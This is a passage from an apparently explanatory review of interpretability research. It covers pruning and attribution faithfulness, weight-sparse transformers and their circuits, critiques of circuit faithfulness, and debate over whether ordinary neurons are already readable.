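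The overlap has to be compared with what chance would produce, though, especially for short texts. Two random selections of 20 words from a 25-word question would share 80% of their words on average. Comparing only the top five words is a much stricter test, because two random selections of five would share only 20%.

The researchers also compared the attributions with words that four people had marked as relevant, and agreement stayed broadly stable under pruning. The researchers conclude that explanations can remain plausible to people while becoming less faithful to the model. That may be right, but the annotators marked only 23 different texts per dataset and often disagreed with each other. The results could also occur if the model kept relying on much the same words but became less confident.

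### Why the image and language results differ

The image studies mostly found better explanations after moderate pruning, and the language study mostly found worse ones. Their methods have little in common:

| | ImageNette | Traffic signs | Five language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10% to 70% of single weights | 10% to 20% of weights or filters | up to 16 attention layers |
| Training after pruning | weights reset, then retrained | some versions | none |
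| Attributions | gradients | gradients | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
| Deletion test | fall in accuracy | fall in accuracy | change in confidence |

Retraining may be part of the explanation, because it lets a network adjust to what was removed. It can't be the whole explanation, since some of the traffic-sign networks were not retrained after pruning and still did better than the full network on American signs. Removing a few small weights also changes a network much less than removing whole attention layers does. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

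The deletion test may account for some of the difference, because its result depends on the network as well as the explanation. Suppose a full network can recognise a cat by either its ears or its tail, and pruning leaves only the part that recognises ears. A correct map of the full network highlights both features, and a correct map of the pruned network highlights only the ears. If we erase the ears, the full network still recognises the cat but the pruned one doesn't. The pruned network's map therefore scores as more faithful, even though both maps are correct.

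In the traffic-sign experiments, an unpruned ResNet kept almost the same accuracy as the pixels its maps ranked highest were removed. Suwal and colleagues take this to mean that the maps were unfaithful, but the network may instead have recognised the signs from the remaining pixels.

Deletion scores tend to rise when a network loses a backup, but scores based on confidence tend to fall when the network becomes less confident. The image tests counted right answers, so a loss of confidence alone wouldn't affect them. The same change to a network could therefore look like an improvement in one literature and a decline in the other.

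Deletion scores are more useful for comparing two explanations of the same network than for comparing explanations of different networks. Deleting random words or pixels from each network's input would help, because it shows how fragile that network is to any deletion. To test whether an explanation carries over, one could also delete the pruned network's top-ranked words from the original network's input. For example, the original's confidence might fall by 0.40 when it loses its own top words, by 0.10 when it loses random words, and by 0.35 when it loses the pruned network's top words. The pruned network's ranking would then keep 0.25/0.30, or 83%, of the original ranking's advantage over random deletion.

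Neither the language study nor the two Suwal studies report this test, which would need little extra computation. Liebenwein and colleagues ran a similar test in the opposite direction, showing that pruned networks could still classify images from the pixels most informative to the original networks.

### Using attributions to decide what to prune

Some researchers explain the full network first and use the explanation to decide what to remove. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom and colleagues (2021) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted category and passes it back through the network. The method divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs supplied three quarters and one quarter of its total, they receive 3 and 1. Yeom and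 colleagues added up the relevance of each filter over a set of reference images and removed the filters with the lowest totals. They recommend this pruning method particularly for adapting a classifier to a new task with too few images for fine-tuning.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi et al., 2025) extended this approach to language models. The method's purpose depends on the reference texts. General text gives a ranking for compression, and examples of one task give a candidate circuit. Examples of unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, identify parts that one might remove to correct the model.

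This approach has an advantage for explanation because the scores describe the original network, before pruning. Pruning then tests the scores, since removing the low-scored parts should barely change the outputs if those parts contribute little. Passing this test doesn't show that the high-scored parts work as the explanation claims. A part that is inactive on every reference example scores zero even if it matters on other inputs, so the reference examples need to include the rare cases that pruned networks tend to get wrong.

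## Are networks trained to be sparse easier to explain?

Most of the methods so far start from a finished network, where nearly every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. Researchers can instead hold most of the weights at zero throughout training, so that the network has to learn its task with few connections. They then prune this network to find the circuit for each behaviour.

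Pruning a finished network doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a trained vision transformer made the remaining weights more modular (they fell into more separate groups) but did not shrink the circuits behind its predictions. When the researchers compared circuits of equal fidelity and held the model's LayerNorm scaling fixed, four pruned models needed slightly more of their nodes than the full model did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Without these controls, the pruned models' circuits can look far simpler. The values used to replace removed nodes may explain some of the increase. When the researchers used values from other images instead of averages, one model that had lost 90% of its weights no longer had measurably larger circuits.

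### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small, sparse transformers to predict Python code. They wanted to avoid polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A neuron with only a few connections has less opportunity to represent many concepts.

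Their training procedure repeats three steps:

1. Adjust all the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights by absolute value and set the rest to zero.
3. During the first half of training, slightly reduce the number of weights to keep next time.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because step 1 still adjusts it and it may then be among the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at each point in the network. They left one part dense, a table of which token usually follows which, so that the few nonzero weights elsewhere didn't have to store this information.

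### Finding the circuits and counting their edges

The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one task, the network must tell whether a variable holds a string or a set, and in another, whether a list needs one closing bracket or two.

For each task, they trained a mask over the network's nodes, using a loss that penalises wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. These nodes are much smaller than the heads and MLPs used in most circuit searches. A node is a neuron, a single number (or "channel") in a head's query, key or value, or a point where a part reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Nodes outside the circuit are fixed at their average value over the training data. They searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on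 the right token.

Gao and colleagues used averages instead of values from a paired prompt because both prompts in a string-or-set pair contain the same variable name. Swapping values between them would therefore miss the nodes that copy the name.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten neurons and the ten channels they could read from. A dense model has 100 edges between them, while a model with one nonzero weight in ten has about 10, even if both circuits need the same nodes.

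Counting nodes is therefore a useful check. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) does this with two-layer models trained on simple stories. All three sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one on two tasks. On a third task, only two of them did, and the reduction was smaller. So the advantage seems real, but it depends on the task.

Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced the circuit's nodes with averages and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, at least with this replacement value.

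### How the model closes a quotation

The clearest circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and one that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow one at a time. The steps below combine the paper's account with the simpler one in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025):

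1. The opening quote writes to one residual channel if it is single and to another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it classifies them.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is a roughly constant positive number, so the head attends to the earlier token with a high key, which is the opening quote.
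4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double quote, and a negative value raises the score of the single quote.

For example, suppose query times key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening quote then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the attention. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88, which is enough to choose the right token.

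The two neurons, the query–key channel and the value channel have only 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The explanation is less exact on ordinary code, where some of the nodes also respond to other things. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's loss on ordinary code about 18% as much as removing the head's output did, so the query must carry some information that the explanation leaves out.

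### Predicting the full model's mistakes

The bracket circuit is stronger evidence because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

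The unpruned model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also caused the opposite mistake on a flat list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it. Few of the circuits in earlier sections have passed a test like this.

Even these small circuits took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three they studied closely, chosen because they looked simple. For the bracket circuit, they removed redundant nodes by hand and rescaled two other nodes to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

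### Circuits that the sparse model doesn't use

Pruning a sparse model can still produce a circuit that the model does not use. Drori showed this with a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar score, so a larger circuit is only a weak sign that the model does not use it.

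The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but attended to every token equally in the pruned model. The pruned circuit worked only because its value nodes were almost inactive on other words. Some nodes also changed function. For example, one was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one.

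A third task shows how much this can matter. The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well:

| First name, second name | Right word | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
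| leo, mia | him | him | him |
| rita, mia | her | her | him |

The full model gave the right word an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't have been using the second rule alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs.

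One possible cause is LayerNorm, which divides the state by its size. Suppose the full model's state has a size of 10 and a component of 0.5 towards the right answer, which LayerNorm reduces to 0.05. The circuit left after pruning might have a component of only 0.1, but if its state has shrunk to a size of 0.2, division gives 0.5, ten times as much as in the full model. When Drori fixed the divisor at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger. They also followed the right rule more often in one model but less often in a smaller one, so LayerNorm can't be the only cause.

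### How far does the criticism apply?

Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard, under which one could replace any node outside the circuit with its value on any other input. They argue that replacing those nodes with their averages is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a model into unusual states should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but a search selects for the rare choices that help. They also ran 256 pruning attempts per model and task to tune the search, which gave it more chances to find such choices.

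However, Drori replaced pruned nodes with zeros instead of averages because zeros gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter who appears to belong to the OpenAI team praised the examples of nodes changing function, but said that zeros had generally given larger circuits in the team's experiments. The replacement value may therefore not be the only difference between the two sets of experiments. The bracket circuit also predicted the full model's mistakes, which would be a strange coincidence if the circuit were an artefact of pruning.

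Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. I think that's right, but the flaw also affects the main evidence for sparse training, because the 16-fold figure comes from the same kind of pruning. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with a stricter search.

Another commenter on Drori's post suggests a test in which the search chooses which nodes to keep, and an opponent then chooses which of the other nodes to switch off, trying to make the circuit fail. A circuit that relies on two removed nodes cancelling each other would fail this test, because the opponent could switch off one and leave the other on. The idea resembles the patching robustness of Hadad and colleagues, but it has no proof.

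### What sparsity costs

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. Training for longer improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

Size is the bigger obstacle. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which they can't do when the nonzero weights are scattered. On one widely used processor, the block-multiplying units are about 16 times as fast as everything else combined.

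In a post introducing the paper, Gao therefore considers it unlikely that anyone will train a frontier model this way, and aims instead for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-3 (2020), though even that goal is far away.

### Bridges to an existing model

If sparse models can't replace dense ones, they might still explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention part and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's state into a sparse-model state, and a decoder, which goes the other way. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder also zeroes all but its largest outputs. Besides ordinary prediction, training rewards three things:

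- The bridges should translate each model's states accurately into the other's.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model finishes, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The researchers could then change one node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, they gave both four-layer models a string that opened with a double quote and moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. The translated change steeply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was in the right direction but weaker.

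These tests show that the dense model has a direction for quote type and that later layers use it. They don't show that the dense model computes the quote type with two neurons, or finds the opening quote with a single key channel. The bridges make the two models' states agree between layers, but each dense layer could still compute the next state differently from the sparse one. A better test would be to predict a new mistake from the sparse circuit and look for it in the bridged dense model, as the researchers did with long lists in models without bridges. It would also help to compare the translated change with a simpler one, the average difference between the dense model's states on single and double quotes, because the sparse model would have added little if both worked equally well.

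Cross-layer transcoders, another kind of stand-in, read a model's state at one layer and write to several later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model with a known circuit, these transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. Bridges should make this shortcut harder because they check the state before every part, but they don't rule out other differences within a part.

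### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged one reason for training sparse models. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, argues that superposition was mostly a misreading. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

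Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had long treated it as a sign that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He argues that other neurons begin responding during training to patterns related to the ones they first detected. One language neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

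The evidence depends heavily on what counts as one job for a neuron. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. A useful check would be to have people use only a neuron's description to predict its activations on new text, including the weak ones, which are the easiest to leave out of a description.

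Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless description could do something quite different when combined with others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

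### What is left of the case for sparse training

If Cammarata is right, sparse training is less necessary for making individual neurons readable. A weaker version of his claim has independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues then used the neurons to trace circuits, which suggests that researchers can study at least some behaviours in ordinary models without sparse training or a substitute for the neurons.

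However, readable neurons don't make the connections readable. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL reads from 1,600 residual channels and writes to 1,600, so it has 3,200 weights, compared with 41 edges for all four main components of the quote circuit. Many of the 3,200 may be interference weights, which link parts of the model without doing anything useful. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage of weight-sparse models is that they don't have interference weights. He describes having to train new models as a downside that his team accepts to get clean circuits.

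The case for sparse training now depends mainly on whether people can read a mechanism directly from a sparse model's weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, begins to test this by using language models to interpret individual weights over all the training data instead of one task. The same test on a dense model whose neurons already have good descriptions would be more decisive. If researchers could predict new mistakes from the dense model's weights and neuron descriptions, as they did from the bracket circuit, it would be hard to justify using 100 times as much computation on a sparse model.
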